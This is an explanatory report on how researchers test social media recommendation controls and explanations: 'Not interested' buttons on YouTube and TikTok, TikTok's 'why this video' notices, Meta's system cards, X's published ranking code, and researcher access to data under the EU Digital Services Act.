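The control has removed 40 percent of the unwanted videos. Since the groups might also differ by chance, researchers often add a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between the rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

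Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos, and p is the rate in both groups combined, 96/800, or 0.12. The gap is 0.06 and the expected variation is about 0.023, so z is about 2.6, just above the 2.58 threshold for significance at the 99 percent level. If the control had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such tests.

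A significant result can go with a large or a tiny effect, because z also depends on how many videos the researchers count:

| Videos per group | Unwanted without the control | Unwanted with the control | Relative reduction | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 18 | 40% | 1.8 |
| 400 | 60 | 36 | 40% | 2.6 |
| 40,000 | 6,000 | 5,700 | 5% | 3.0 |

The control in the top row is as strong as the one below it, but the test is too small to confirm the effect. The control in the bottom row easily passes the test, although hardly any user would notice its effect. Even with 400 videos per group, the 99 percent confidence interval for the fall in prevalence still runs from 0.1 to 11.9 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

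The z-test also assumes that the videos are independent, but videos in the same feed are not. If an account happens to get one extra poker video and watches it, more may follow. Kaplan and colleagues used this test at the 99 percent level, combining 200 videos from each of two accounts. If those 400 videos carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, z in the invented example would drop from 2.6 to 1.8. Repeating the whole experiment with new accounts, as they did five times for each topic, protects against this problem better than counting more videos from the same feeds.

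Even if the effect is real, whether the control does what users were told depends on the promise. A 40 percent reduction would fulfil Meta's promise that the "X" on Facebook posts leads to "fewer posts like it", but it would break a promise to stop showing poker, because 60 percent of the unwanted videos would remain. Ana, who wanted no more poker, could reasonably say that the button had failed 36 times. Kaplan and colleagues say of their own results that a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect. Mozilla drew the same distinction in *Does This Button Work?*, concluding that YouTube's controls influence recommendations but let most unwanted videos through.

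The same control can look weak or strong depending on the baseline, because people who have never shown interest in a topic still see some of it. On Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok accounts with no history of interest in either topic, 8.5 percent of videos were about cooking but only 1.5 percent were about sports betting. Suppose 8 percent of the videos shown to someone with no history of interest in poker were about poker. Ana's history would then have added seven percentage points, bringing her feed to 15 percent poker, and the control would have removed six, bringing it down to 9 percent. A company could correctly say that the control had undone 86 percent of the personalisation, and a critic could correctly say that it had left 60 percent of the poker.

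### Choices that can change the answer

A person or a program has to label every video. Liu and colleagues had two researchers label whole channels instead of individual videos, which saves time but counts a political channel's music videos as political. On a first sample, the researchers' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. After they discussed their disagreements and revised their instructions, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.95.

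Kaplan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label videos by topic and checked its labels against those of four people. It was right at least about 94 percent of the time for each topic but missed about one in five cooking videos. If it missed one in five poker videos in both groups of the invented example, the counts would fall to 48 and about 29. The relative reduction would still be about 40 percent, but z would fall to 2.3 and the result would no longer be significant. If the model wrongly labelled 2 percent of the other videos as poker, it would add about seven to each group and shrink the apparent reduction to 35 percent.

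Mozilla's volunteers could reject any video, so Mozilla had to judge recommendations by similarity instead of topic. Twenty-four research assistants classified 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model estimated the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs. Mozilla counted any later recommendation similar to a rejected video as bad, while accepting that one complaint perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. The results of such a test depend heavily on the threshold for similarity. When Mosnar and colleagues compared TikTok feeds in different countries, the feeds looked almost unrelated under a strict measure of shared hashtags, but most pairs of videos counted as similar under a looser measure that needed only one partial match.

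The length of a test can reverse its result. In Mosnar and colleagues' audit, some accounts liked videos on their assigned interests, while others only watched them for longer. The accounts that liked videos got a shrinking share of such videos for roughly the first 1,000, but the share then rose above that of the other accounts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that after an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, but the homepage took longer. An auditor who stopped early, or looked at only one of the two pages, would have reached a different conclusion. Liu and colleagues' accounts ran for less than six hours on average, too short to show whether an effect lasts until the next week. A test of Meta's promise to lower a score "temporarily" would mainly need to establish whether the effect lasts that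 long.

The account's behavior apart from pressing the button also affects the result. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts watched each unwanted video before marking it "Not interested", so every complaint came with a sign of interest. A person who pressed the button immediately might see a stronger effect, while someone who used it only occasionally might see a weaker one. Solarova and colleagues also warn that details such as account settings and session length can change an audit's conclusions.

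Finally, a test in which every account uses the control is weak evidence of its effect in a population where many people don't. In Liu and colleagues' survey, about 56 percent of people knew of "Not interested", and of those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, about 83 percent had used it in response. If the invented control had the same uptake, and everyone who had tried it used it as diligently as the test accounts, it would remove about 19 percent of unwanted videos across all affected users instead of 40 percent. A company could raise that figure by making the button more visible, without changing the recommender system.

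### Getting access

Large platforms' terms of service generally forbid people to run accounts with software or collect data automatically. The companies have good reason for these rules, since spammers and political manipulators use the same methods, but the rules also give a company power over the people who test its claims. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts near the end of their audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit. The team suspected that TikTok had detected the accounts because a faulty connection service placed some of them in the wrong country. Pecher and colleagues lost none of their 68 accounts. Bans can also distort results, because the accounts that survive may be those whose behaviour looked least suspicious. Mosnar and colleagues want platforms to exempt legitimate research, and Mozilla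 has called for laws that protect researchers who work in the public interest.

Platforms have also closed tools they once offered. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) recounts that Twitter withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Boutopoulou, a member of a publicly funded British taskforce on access to platform data, argues that outsiders need such data to find out whether new protections for teenagers work. The closures affect tests of a button less directly. Mosnar and colleagues note that data from these interfaces describe the content on a platform but not how its algorithm behaves. The data could still help rule out other explanations for a test's result, for example by showing that poker videos had become rarer everywhere after a tournament.

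Article 40 of the DSA was supposed to open a more dependable route in the EU. In principle, it could give vetted researchers records that outsiders lack, such as how often people press "Not interested" and what they see in the following weeks. Researchers would have to connect their request to a risk to society, which should be easier if the button fails to remove gambling or dieting videos than if it fails to remove gardening videos.

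However, the law does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised datasets they define in advance. To test a button, a researcher needs to follow individual feeds before and after people press it, but a table of monthly totals would show only how many people pressed it.

By late 2026 access under the article was still developing. In September Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave a conference talk on using it for research. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on the talk, calls the access helpful, "but not a perfect solution". Slovenia's communications regulator scheduled an event for 2 December to introduce researchers to their options (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*).

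Researchers' access also depends on the platform. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT joined the list of very large services only in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so before then researchers could not use the article's route to non-public data to study their controls.

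## Explanations: do they give the real reasons?

Users can sometimes test a "Why am I seeing this?" notice more easily than a feedback button. If TikTok tells Ana that she is seeing a poker video because she commented on similar ones, but she has never commented on anything, she knows the reason is false without a second account. Confirming that a stated reason is the real one is much harder, because only the company can see what raised the video's score.

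### From thousands of signals to one sentence

Meta wrote in 2023 that its AI systems on Facebook and Instagram use thousands of signals. A notice explaining why a user was shown a video has room for one or two of them, in everyday words. A company could choose these by measuring how much each part of the user's history added to the video's score and reporting the parts that added most. It could also write sentences in advance, such as "You follow this account", and have a separate program attach whichever ones seem to fit. The second method is simpler, but it can produce a reason that had no part in the ranking, and the user would see the same kind of sentence either way.

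In the invented example of Ana's feed, suppose the company reruns its ranking with parts of her history deleted. Before she pressed "Not interested", the poker video scored 5.65 and the gardening video 2.70. Without the like she gave a poker clip last week, the poker video would have scored 5.50 and still come first. Without her record of watching poker videos to the end, it would have scored 2.20 and ranked below the gardening video. The table compares four notices the company might show her.

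| Notice | Is it true? | Did it make the difference? | Is it specific to her? | Can she act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You commented on similar videos" | No, she has never commented | No | It looks specific | No, she has no comment to delete |
| "This video is popular in your country" | Perhaps | No | No, everyone in the country could get it | No |
| "You liked a poker video" | Yes | No, the video would have come first anyway | Yes | She can remove the like, but the video stays on top |
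| "You watched poker videos to the end" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by deleting them from her history or skipping the next ones |

The notice about the like may be the most misleading of the four, because Ana would recognise it as true. She might remove the like, see just as much poker and conclude that nothing she does changes what she sees.

Even a company with full access to its own system can find it hard to name the main reason. If Ana also followed a poker player, deleting only the follow or only the viewing record might leave the video on top, while deleting both would move it down. An accurate notice would then have to mention both.

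### "You commented on similar videos"

TikTok introduced its notices in December 2022. To see one, a user opens the share panel on a video and taps a question mark called "Why this video". TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) lists possible reasons, including what the user has watched, liked, shared, commented on or searched for, the accounts she follows, and what is recent or popular in her region. The company said it had tried to make the technical details of its models easier to understand, and promised more detailed explanations over time.

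Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested TikTok's explanations with sock-puppet accounts. According to Mosnar and colleagues' summary of the design, some accounts did not engage with videos, while others liked videos, shared them or followed other accounts. The team collected the recommended videos and any explanations TikTok gave. They then compared each explanation with the video's metadata and the account's activity to judge whether the explanations were accurate and comprehensive.

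Many of the explanations were inaccurate. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. The researchers knew this reason was false, even without seeing inside TikTok's system, because their own software had carried out all of the account's activity.

Mosnar and colleagues found gaps in TikTok's records of scripted accounts. These gaps could explain why a notice left out something an account had done, but not why a notice cited a comment the account never made. TikTok may have attached the explanation without checking the account's history, or its program may have inferred the comment from the behaviour of similar users. The audit cannot show which of these happened.

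Social Media Today, a trade news site, noted when the tool appeared that TikTok introduces the reasons with "may include". Like Meta's "may have", this wording is still accurate if the action listed was real but didn't influence the ranking, but not if the explanation cites a comment that never existed.

The error also makes the notice less useful to people who do comment. If they saw the same reason on 40 percent of their videos, it would be only about 1.2 times as common for them as for someone who has never written a comment (0.40 / 0.34), so they could learn almost nothing from it about whether their comments had mattered. The 34 percent applies to one sentence, shown to an account for which it could never be true, and is not an overall error rate for TikTok's explanations.

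Mousavi and colleagues also found that some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. Popularity could be the most accurate reason available for many videos. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere and colleagues estimated from scripted accounts and donated records that TikTok bases only about 30 to 50 percent of the videos it shows on the user's own interests and interactions. But if the same generic reason accompanies every video, a user can't tell which videos TikTok chose because of her behaviour and which it showed her to test her interest.

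Vombatkere and colleagues argue that their method could supply more detailed explanations. It measures how closely a video is related to others the person has already seen, so a notice could in principle show Ana the particular poker videos behind a recommendation. But an explanation from an outside model like this would be a reconstruction, which might fit her history perfectly and still differ from TikTok's actual calculation.

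The audit could expose false reasons, but it couldn't establish that the true ones had affected the ranking. Researchers could test that with matched accounts. If one account had liked cooking videos and was told "You liked similar videos", but saw no more cooking videos than a matched account that had liked nothing, the reason would be true but wouldn't have affected the ranking.

The audit came out in May 2024, so its data come from the tool's first year and a half. Mosnar and colleagues used some of its measures in their own tests in early 2025, but they tested how actions change the feed, not whether TikTok explains it correctly. They found that older TikTok results no longer held, so 34 percent may not be the current rate. It is still unclear whether TikTok has corrected the mistake, but a researcher could find out by checking the explanations for a few hundred videos on an account that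 never comments.

Solarova and colleagues still cited the figure in 2026 because of a risk to the independent audits that EU law requires. An auditor who uses a platform's explanations to judge its recommender's transparency may be relying on faulty information from the company being audited.

### Gaps in coverage, and what users think

Many recommendations come with no explanation. According to *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025), X explained only its advertisements, not recommended posts or accounts. Instagram explained advertisements, posts and its Explore page, but not reels or suggested accounts. The finding about reels conflicts with Meta's June 2023 announcement that it had extended its explanations to Reels, unless they appeared only on some reels or in some versions of the app. The paper also found that the explanations on Facebook,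 Instagram and X were general and static, with the same basic reasoning for every kind of user.

Researchers know little about which notices people come across in ordinary use. To learn more, *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 515 American adults. *Understanding the "Why"* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) asked 120 people to judge the explanations of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X in described situations. The participants were generally satisfied, though many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or style of explanation.

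The participants could judge whether a notice was clear but not whether it was true, because they were responding to a described situation and had no history of their own to check it against. For example, "You commented on similar videos" is clear even when it is false. A company could therefore get good ratings for false explanations, and the doubts of sceptical participants may be a better guide than participants' satisfaction.

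### Meta's system cards

Meta published 22 system cards in June 2023, 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram. They covered the main feeds and features such as Marketplace, notifications and "People You May Know". Each card had four parts: an overview of the system, a step-by-step explanation of how it works, the ways a user can customise the results, and a description of the main prediction models with examples of the signals they use.

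Meta chose those models using internal tools it had built to measure how much each one affected the system. Engineers helped translate the signals into words. The cards presented only the "top ten most important" models. Meta said it had learned from users and experts that too much technical detail can "sometimes obfuscate transparency".

The Mozilla Foundation criticised the cards that summer for not explaining how Meta makes choices in which its revenue can conflict with the public interest. Meta described Facebook's feed as a "balanced combination" of the outputs of two AI systems, one for posts from a person's own connections and one for suggestions from elsewhere, but didn't explain how it struck the balance. It also didn't say how it weighs showing people more of what they already like against helping them discover something new.

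It also objected that Meta never defined the "most relevant and valuable" content its models are supposed to find. It concluded from other passages that Meta meant the content people are most likely to engage with. For Ana, that would be poker, which she has told the system she doesn't want.

The foundation's third complaint concerned a Meta paper on system-level transparency, which had proposed that a card should take a real input and show, step by step, how the system processes it. None of the cards Meta published did this.

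Meta's worry about excessive detail is reasonable, and the foundation also thought that parts of Meta's explanations were overwhelming. It quoted a passage full of the names of research models that hardly any user would recognise. But the worry doesn't justify these omissions. Meta could have explained in one sentence which goal wins when two conflict. A worked example that followed one invented user and three posts through the system would probably be easier to understand than ten lists of signals. Meta could also have kept the cards simple and put the detail in a second document for auditors. The foundation recommended separate information for different readers.

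Its strongest accusation goes further than its evidence. It claims that if information doesn't serve its purpose, the company has very likely attempted "transparency washing", creating an illusion of openness. But useless information can also come from a badly designed attempt to be open, and the text of a card isn't enough to tell which happened.

Three years later, Meta had answered none of these criticisms in its card for Facebook's recommended posts, updated on 24 June 2026. The card still has the same four parts. It lists ten predictions with five signals each, but gives no weights, order of importance or worked example. Meta still doesn't define "relevant and valuable". The card supports the foundation's reading, because Meta writes in consecutive sentences that its models predict what people will find most relevant and valuable, and that they help select what people are "most likely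 to engage with".

The card has become vaguer about which predictions matter most. In 2023 Meta presented the ten models as the most important, but the 2026 card describes its ten as "some of the significant predictions", so readers can no longer assume that a prediction missing from the list matters less than those on it. The card is also carelessly edited, since two of the lists contain the same signal twice and one entry reads "How long have you been seen the triggered post".

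One signal the card lists for predicting how long Ana will spend on a post is the number of videos she has viewed on each topic. Knowing this would help her guess why poker keeps coming back, but she could not learn from the card how much the signal counts relative to her complaints. Researchers could test whether a listed signal changes the feed at all, but they could not check the size of the effect against Meta's account, because Meta has not stated one.

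### What readers can learn from X's code

X has published far more about its ranking than Meta has. When X released its first code on 31 March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer's audit). The researcher Sol Messing called the release "highly redacted, incomplete", but saw no sign that the code was fake.

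Incomplete code can still reveal reasons that no notice gives. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code X released in 2023 raised the score of a post if its author had a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription. It multiplied the score by four for viewers who followed the author and by two for those who didn't. Someone wondering why they were shown a stranger's post could learn from the code that the author's subscription had contributed.

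By the September 2025 release, these multipliers had disappeared or sat in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still received the checkmark as an input, but nobody outside X could tell whether it raised or lowered a score. X had published more code, but the code was less informative. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media researcher Gregor Wiedemann made the same objection to a rewritten version that X released in January 2026. He argued that preferences once visible as rules were now inside a trained model. He also expected the model to favour angry and populist posts, since it had learned from what attracts reactions. That is plausible, but readers can't confirm it from the code.

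Bekavac and Mayer graded the parts of the 2025 system by how much an outsider could find out about them. Their example was a reply by someone with a blue checkmark, considered for a viewer who doesn't follow its author. The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours was fully readable. Two later rules each multiplied the reply's score by 0.75, one because it was a reply and one because it came from outside the viewer's network, leaving 56.25% of the original score. But X could change both numbers without changing the published code. X calculated the original score by combining the output of an unreleased model with weights that were all set to zero in the published files. A reader who took those files literally would have concluded that likes, replies and reports had no effect on ranking.

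Readers can even infer false reasons from published code. The 2025 release still contained parts of the 2023 system that the newer system never used, including 17 old ranking weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. X had not marked these parts as obsolete. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in this unused code. They wrote that if they had not checked which parts were connected to the live system, they would have mistaken these references for gaps in it.

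X's released code allows only a partial check of one of the company's assurances. Grok, X's language model, can label posts as left, right or neutral, and a comment in the code states that the label is used only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. A review of the code found no filter or ranking step that used the label. But it also found code that could record how many posts of each kind X had shown to each viewer, and it couldn't establish whether systems outside the release used those records.

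The weights that X released in August 2026 filled the largest gap. Antipov reported, for example, that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. Musk had promised in January to release new versions every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land. By autumn X was updating the code often enough that Mick had recorded five successive weights for "Not interested" since August.

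Even with the weights, the code doesn't explain an individual recommendation. In May 2026 X added a program that runs the published ranking from beginning to end. It comes close to the worked example that Meta's research paper proposed, since anyone with the skills can enter data and examine the result. The result would match someone's live feed only if the program used the same trained model and the same records of that person's behaviour, which are private.

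Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Musk announced on 15 July 2026 that X would release its entire code after a security review. He also said he would invite outside reviewers to verify that the running system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a review would matter more than another release, because outside reviewers with access inside the company could compare the code and the running system directly.

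Months later the public code still had gaps. In late November X added a rule that takes away a post's points for predicted replies if Grok labels the post as fishing for replies. Mick found the rule and X's description of it, but the switch that turns it on was not in the public code. He guessed that it was on. A user whose post suddenly reached fewer people could therefore know of a possible reason but not find out whether it applied.

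Bekavac and Mayer recommend using scripted accounts to check the code against the live feed, but they did not try this themselves. The weights would be the hardest part to check. Researchers would have to observe many rankings and know what the model had predicted for each post to find out whether a like has a weight of 0.708.

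## Feedback buttons: does "Not interested" work?

Ana may never learn why a poker video reached her, but she can ask the app to stop sending them, usually with a button called "Not interested". Three experiments, two on YouTube and one on TikTok, have measured the button's effect, with very different results. In 2022 one team found that it prevented 11 percent of unwanted YouTube recommendations, and another found that it removed 88 percent. In a TikTok test published in 2026 it removed 84 percent, although the unwanted topic came back in some later runs.

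### What people expect of the button

The name "Not interested" expresses the user's opinion without specifying how the platform will respond. According to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, TikTok describes its version of the button as one way to let the algorithm know that a person no longer wants to see specific content.

The survey behind Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* asked volunteers about a time they had tried to control their YouTube recommendations. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3 percent noticed no change, 27.6 percent noticed one, and 23.0 percent described mixed results. Mozilla warns against generalising from its volunteers to other users, but their complaints still show what they had hoped for.

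Among people with mixed results, the most common complaint was that unwanted videos disappeared and then gradually returned. Some blamed themselves for having clicked on one by accident. Others successfully blocked a channel but then got near-identical videos from other channels, or found that their feed improved but they had to keep removing unwanted videos.

One respondent's answer shows how hard such reports are to interpret. YouTube had apparently inferred that she liked music theory. After she rejected many videos on the subject, they fell from half of her homepage to perhaps a sixth. That is a relative reduction of about two thirds, more than any button achieved in Mozilla's own experiment. But she had expected the subject to disappear, and she felt that YouTube had only given it a lower priority.

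### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

That experiment randomly assigned volunteers to groups that differed in what their "Stop Recommending" button sent to YouTube. In the placebo group, it sent nothing. Mozilla found that, compared with the placebo group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent, and "Not interested" 11 percent.

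These reductions are percentages of a small number. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* paired each rejected video with later recommendations. In the placebo group, where YouTube received no feedback, the recommendation resembled the rejected video in about 2.3 percent of pairs, or 23 per 1,000. If the measured reductions applied to that rate, "Not interested" would lower it to about 20 per 1,000 and "Don't recommend channel" to about 13.

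Hardly anyone would notice three fewer videos in a thousand, but the reduction adds up over many recommendations. The average volunteer received about 25,000 during the study. At the placebo rate, roughly 575 of those would resemble a video rejected at the start, and "Not interested" would remove about 63 of them.

The calculation is rough because the reductions and the baseline come from different sets of pairs. The baseline covers all the pairs the placebo group saw, and a model judged their similarity. The reductions come from pairs that research assistants labelled by hand. For most of the labelling, Mozilla gave the assistants pairs with a wide range of predicted risk, and they judged 22 percent bad, almost ten times the ordinary rate.

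Mozilla maintains that the groups can still be compared, and a calculation supports this. Suppose the ratio of bad pairs to good ones was about twelve times as high in the selected sample as on YouTube. A button that halved bad recommendations would then appear to cut them by 44 percent. The selection could have made the buttons look slightly less effective than they are, but it couldn't have made a very effective button look weak.

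Mozilla's definition of a "bad" recommendation may matter more. In one of its examples, a participant rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson on Justin Trudeau and later got a Carlson clip about transgender people. That would be a failure if the participant disliked Carlson, but it might not be if they were only tired of Canadian politics. YouTube had to guess the reason from the button press alone.

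"Don't recommend channel" is a much clearer request. In the placebo group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1 percent among people whose button sent the channel request. That three-quarters reduction would be impressive if the button only expressed a preference, but it gives an instruction, and some recommendations still broke it. The pattern was the same when Mozilla counted only the first week. Some participants may have prompted these recommendations by finding the channel through search and watching it again, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

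Mozilla also tested whether people would give more feedback if it were easier. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, and removing a video from the history means going to another page. Mozilla's button took one click. Participants who saw it gave about 80 pieces of feedback for every 1,000 videos they watched, against 37 among those who had only YouTube's controls. A few people gave feedback so often that this difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla left out everyone with more than 50 submissions, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. The ratio was a little over two to one in both analyses, which makes the finding more convincing.

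The extra button did not measurably reduce how much people watched, so YouTube could probably get twice as much feedback from users like these without losing viewing time.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube dismissed the report. In a statement reprinted by 9to5Google, it said its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints because this "could have negative effects for viewers, like creating echo chambers". It added that Mozilla hadn't taken into account how YouTube's systems work, so it was difficult to learn much from the findings. Spokeswoman Elena Hernandez made the same argument to the New York Times, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*.

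The first part of the reply is a fair objection to Mozilla's measure. If YouTube intends the button to act on only one video, recommending a similar video from another channel doesn't mean the button failed.

But YouTube's reply doesn't explain why people were still recommended videos from channels they had asked it not to recommend. The worry about echo chambers makes sense for political videos, but Mozilla's volunteers were also rejecting gruesome horror clips, and removing those wouldn't narrow anyone's view of the world. If outsiders misunderstand the system, the obvious remedy is for YouTube to explain what each button does. Mozilla complained that the company publishes no specific information about how its system interprets feedback.

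YouTube could also have answered with figures from its own placebo comparisons. New York State alleges that TikTok gave some users a recommendation-reset tool that did not work, as Novak Jones (2026) reported in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*.

### Scripted accounts on YouTube

Two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, Liu and colleagues ran 139 scripted accounts on the same site and found that "Not interested" worked better than anything else they tried. They chose four topics that some users would want to avoid: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism, and channels on the political left and right. The table shows each topic's share of homepage recommendations before and after an account repeated one action 40 times.

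| Repeated action | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Delete a watched video from the history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
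| Watch neutral news | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |
| Only refresh the homepage | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |

Each percentage is based on so few recommendations that small differences between rows mean little. Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" brought a significant fall in all four topics.

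"Not interested" did more than undo the effect of the viewing. Before the accounts had watched anything, antitheism made up 11 percent of their homepages and the political right 9 percent. After they pressed the button, each made up 2 percent. The accounts got no further recommendations from the channels they had complained about, and few from other channels on the topic. These results are hard to reconcile with the impression YouTube gave that its controls don't filter topics. The button may not be designed to do so, but it nearly did for three of these four topics.

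Deleting videos from the history also worked well, but an ordinary user would struggle to do the same. The accounts had watched only 40 videos and deleted them all, while someone who has used YouTube for ten years would have to delete thousands. Even after the accounts deleted everything, antitheism still filled 24 percent of the homepage in that group.

No action had a significant effect on the sidebar, where YouTube recommends videos beside the one that is playing. The topic's share there fell by an average of 9 percent after "Not interested" was used. Liu and colleagues always measured the sidebar beside the same video on the unwanted topic, and they suspect that the video on the screen influences the sidebar more than anything the user did earlier. An earlier audit by another team cleared conspiracy theories from the sidebar, but its final measurement was beside a video debunking them.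 Ana could clean up her homepage with 40 presses, but if she then opened a poker video, she would probably find more poker beside it.

The survey in the same paper suggests that many people would never use "Don't recommend channel" because they don't know about it. Only 35 percent of adult users in the United States do, fewer than know about "Not interested". Far more, 94 percent, know about "Dislike", which was among the weaker options in both YouTube studies.

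### Why the same button came last in one study and first in the other

Both teams tested YouTube in 2022, so a change in the system is not the most likely explanation for the difference. The experiments tested buttons with the same names but otherwise had little in common.

| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who pressed | 6,147 volunteers | Scripted accounts, five for each action and topic |
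| Number of presses | About five per person over up to seven months, on any subject | Up to 40 within hours, all on one subject |
| Viewing between presses | Whatever the person liked | None in the groups that pressed "Not interested" |
| Recommendations counted | Homepage and sidebar together | Homepage, with the sidebar counted separately |
| Counted as unwanted | Videos similar to a rejected one | Videos from channels on the topic |
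| Compared with | A placebo group | The same accounts before the presses |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −43% | −49% |
| Removal from history | −29% | −77% |
| "Not interested" | −11% | −88% |

The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. Removing videos from the history ranked second in both, and "Don't recommend channel" had almost the same figure, although that may be a coincidence because the teams counted different things. The main difference is that "Not interested" went from last in one study to first in the other.

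The number of presses is probably the main reason. If a channel block works roughly like a rule, the first press has most of the effect. If "Not interested" only adds a little evidence to the system's estimate of a person's tastes, as the published code shows it does on X, one press may have almost no effect while 40 on the same subject have a very large one. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each. If those were, say, one horror clip, two political rants and a couple of prank videos, no subject would have received enough presses to make much difference. YouTube hasn't confirmed that its system works this way, but Mozilla similarly suggested that the channel button sends a stronger signal.

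What people watched between presses must also have mattered. A volunteer could reject a video about a war in the morning and watch two more war videos in the evening. The later recommendations would then be a reasonable response to what she had watched, even though Mozilla counted them as failures. The scripted accounts watched nothing once they had begun pressing "Not interested", so the presses were the newest information YouTube had about them.

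The difference in pages explains little of the gap between the results. Even if the button removed 88 percent of unwanted videos from the homepage and none from the sidebar, seven out of every eight unwanted videos would have to appear in the sidebar for the combined figure to drop to 11 percent. That could happen among people who spend most of their time on pages with a video playing, but Mozilla looked at the two pages separately and found the controls only slightly more effective on the homepage.

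The choice of measure does not explain everything either. Counting similar videos favours the channel button, because videos from one channel tend to resemble each other. Counting all videos on a topic works against it, because other channels can replace the blocked one. After Liu and colleagues used the channel button, almost all the remaining on-topic videos came from channels the accounts had not blocked. But when Mozilla left out pairs of videos from the same channel, the channel button still came first.

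Users' ratings are closer to Mozilla's ranking. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in Liu and colleagues' survey who had used the buttons against unwanted recommendations rated "Don't recommend channel" 4.10, deletion from the history 3.76, "Not interested" 3.42 and "Dislike" 2.52. They may have rated the channel block highest only because it is easier to check. Still, they probably use the buttons much as Mozilla's volunteers did, a few times and on whatever annoys them. If so, the two studies would not contradict each other.

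Researchers could settle most of this with one experiment. They would press the button one, five or 40 times on a topic from identical accounts, keep watching that topic occasionally on half of them, and count the results on both pages. Until then, the best estimate is 88 percent for a user who presses the button constantly and watches nothing else, and 11 percent for one who presses it occasionally and otherwise watches as before.

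### Pressing and skipping on TikTok

TikTok's main feed plays one video at a time, so a user who dislikes a video can swipe past it. Using "Not interested" takes more effort, because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues asked whether the button does anything that swiping doesn't.

Their first test used six copies of an account that had watched a lot of cooking videos. Each copy went through 200 more videos. Two copies kept watching the cooking videos, which made up 30.5 percent of their feeds. Two skipped every video within two seconds, and cooking videos made up 16 percent of their feeds. The last two pressed "Not interested" on the cooking videos, and their share was 4.75 percent, not significantly different from the share for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. Compared with continued watching, skipping reduced the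 share of cooking videos by 47.5 percent and pressing "Not interested" reduced it by 84.4 percent.

The accounts that pressed "Not interested" watched each cooking video first, so they differed from the accounts that just watched only in pressing the button. On TikTok, pressing it on every video more than cancelled out the effect of watching, whereas in Ana's invented feed, one press could not overcome hours of viewing.

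A share of 4.75 percent across two accounts means 19 cooking videos, so each account needed about ten presses, not 40. That is manageable for someone who really wants a topic gone, provided she knows where the button is and presses it every time.

The main experiment compared pressing the button with skipping, and repeated the comparison five times for each of three topics. Before the accounts showed any disinterest, sports betting had reached 44.5 percent of one feed and fitness 38 percent of another. Both pressing and skipping then lowered the topic's share in every run, but pressing didn't always lower it more.

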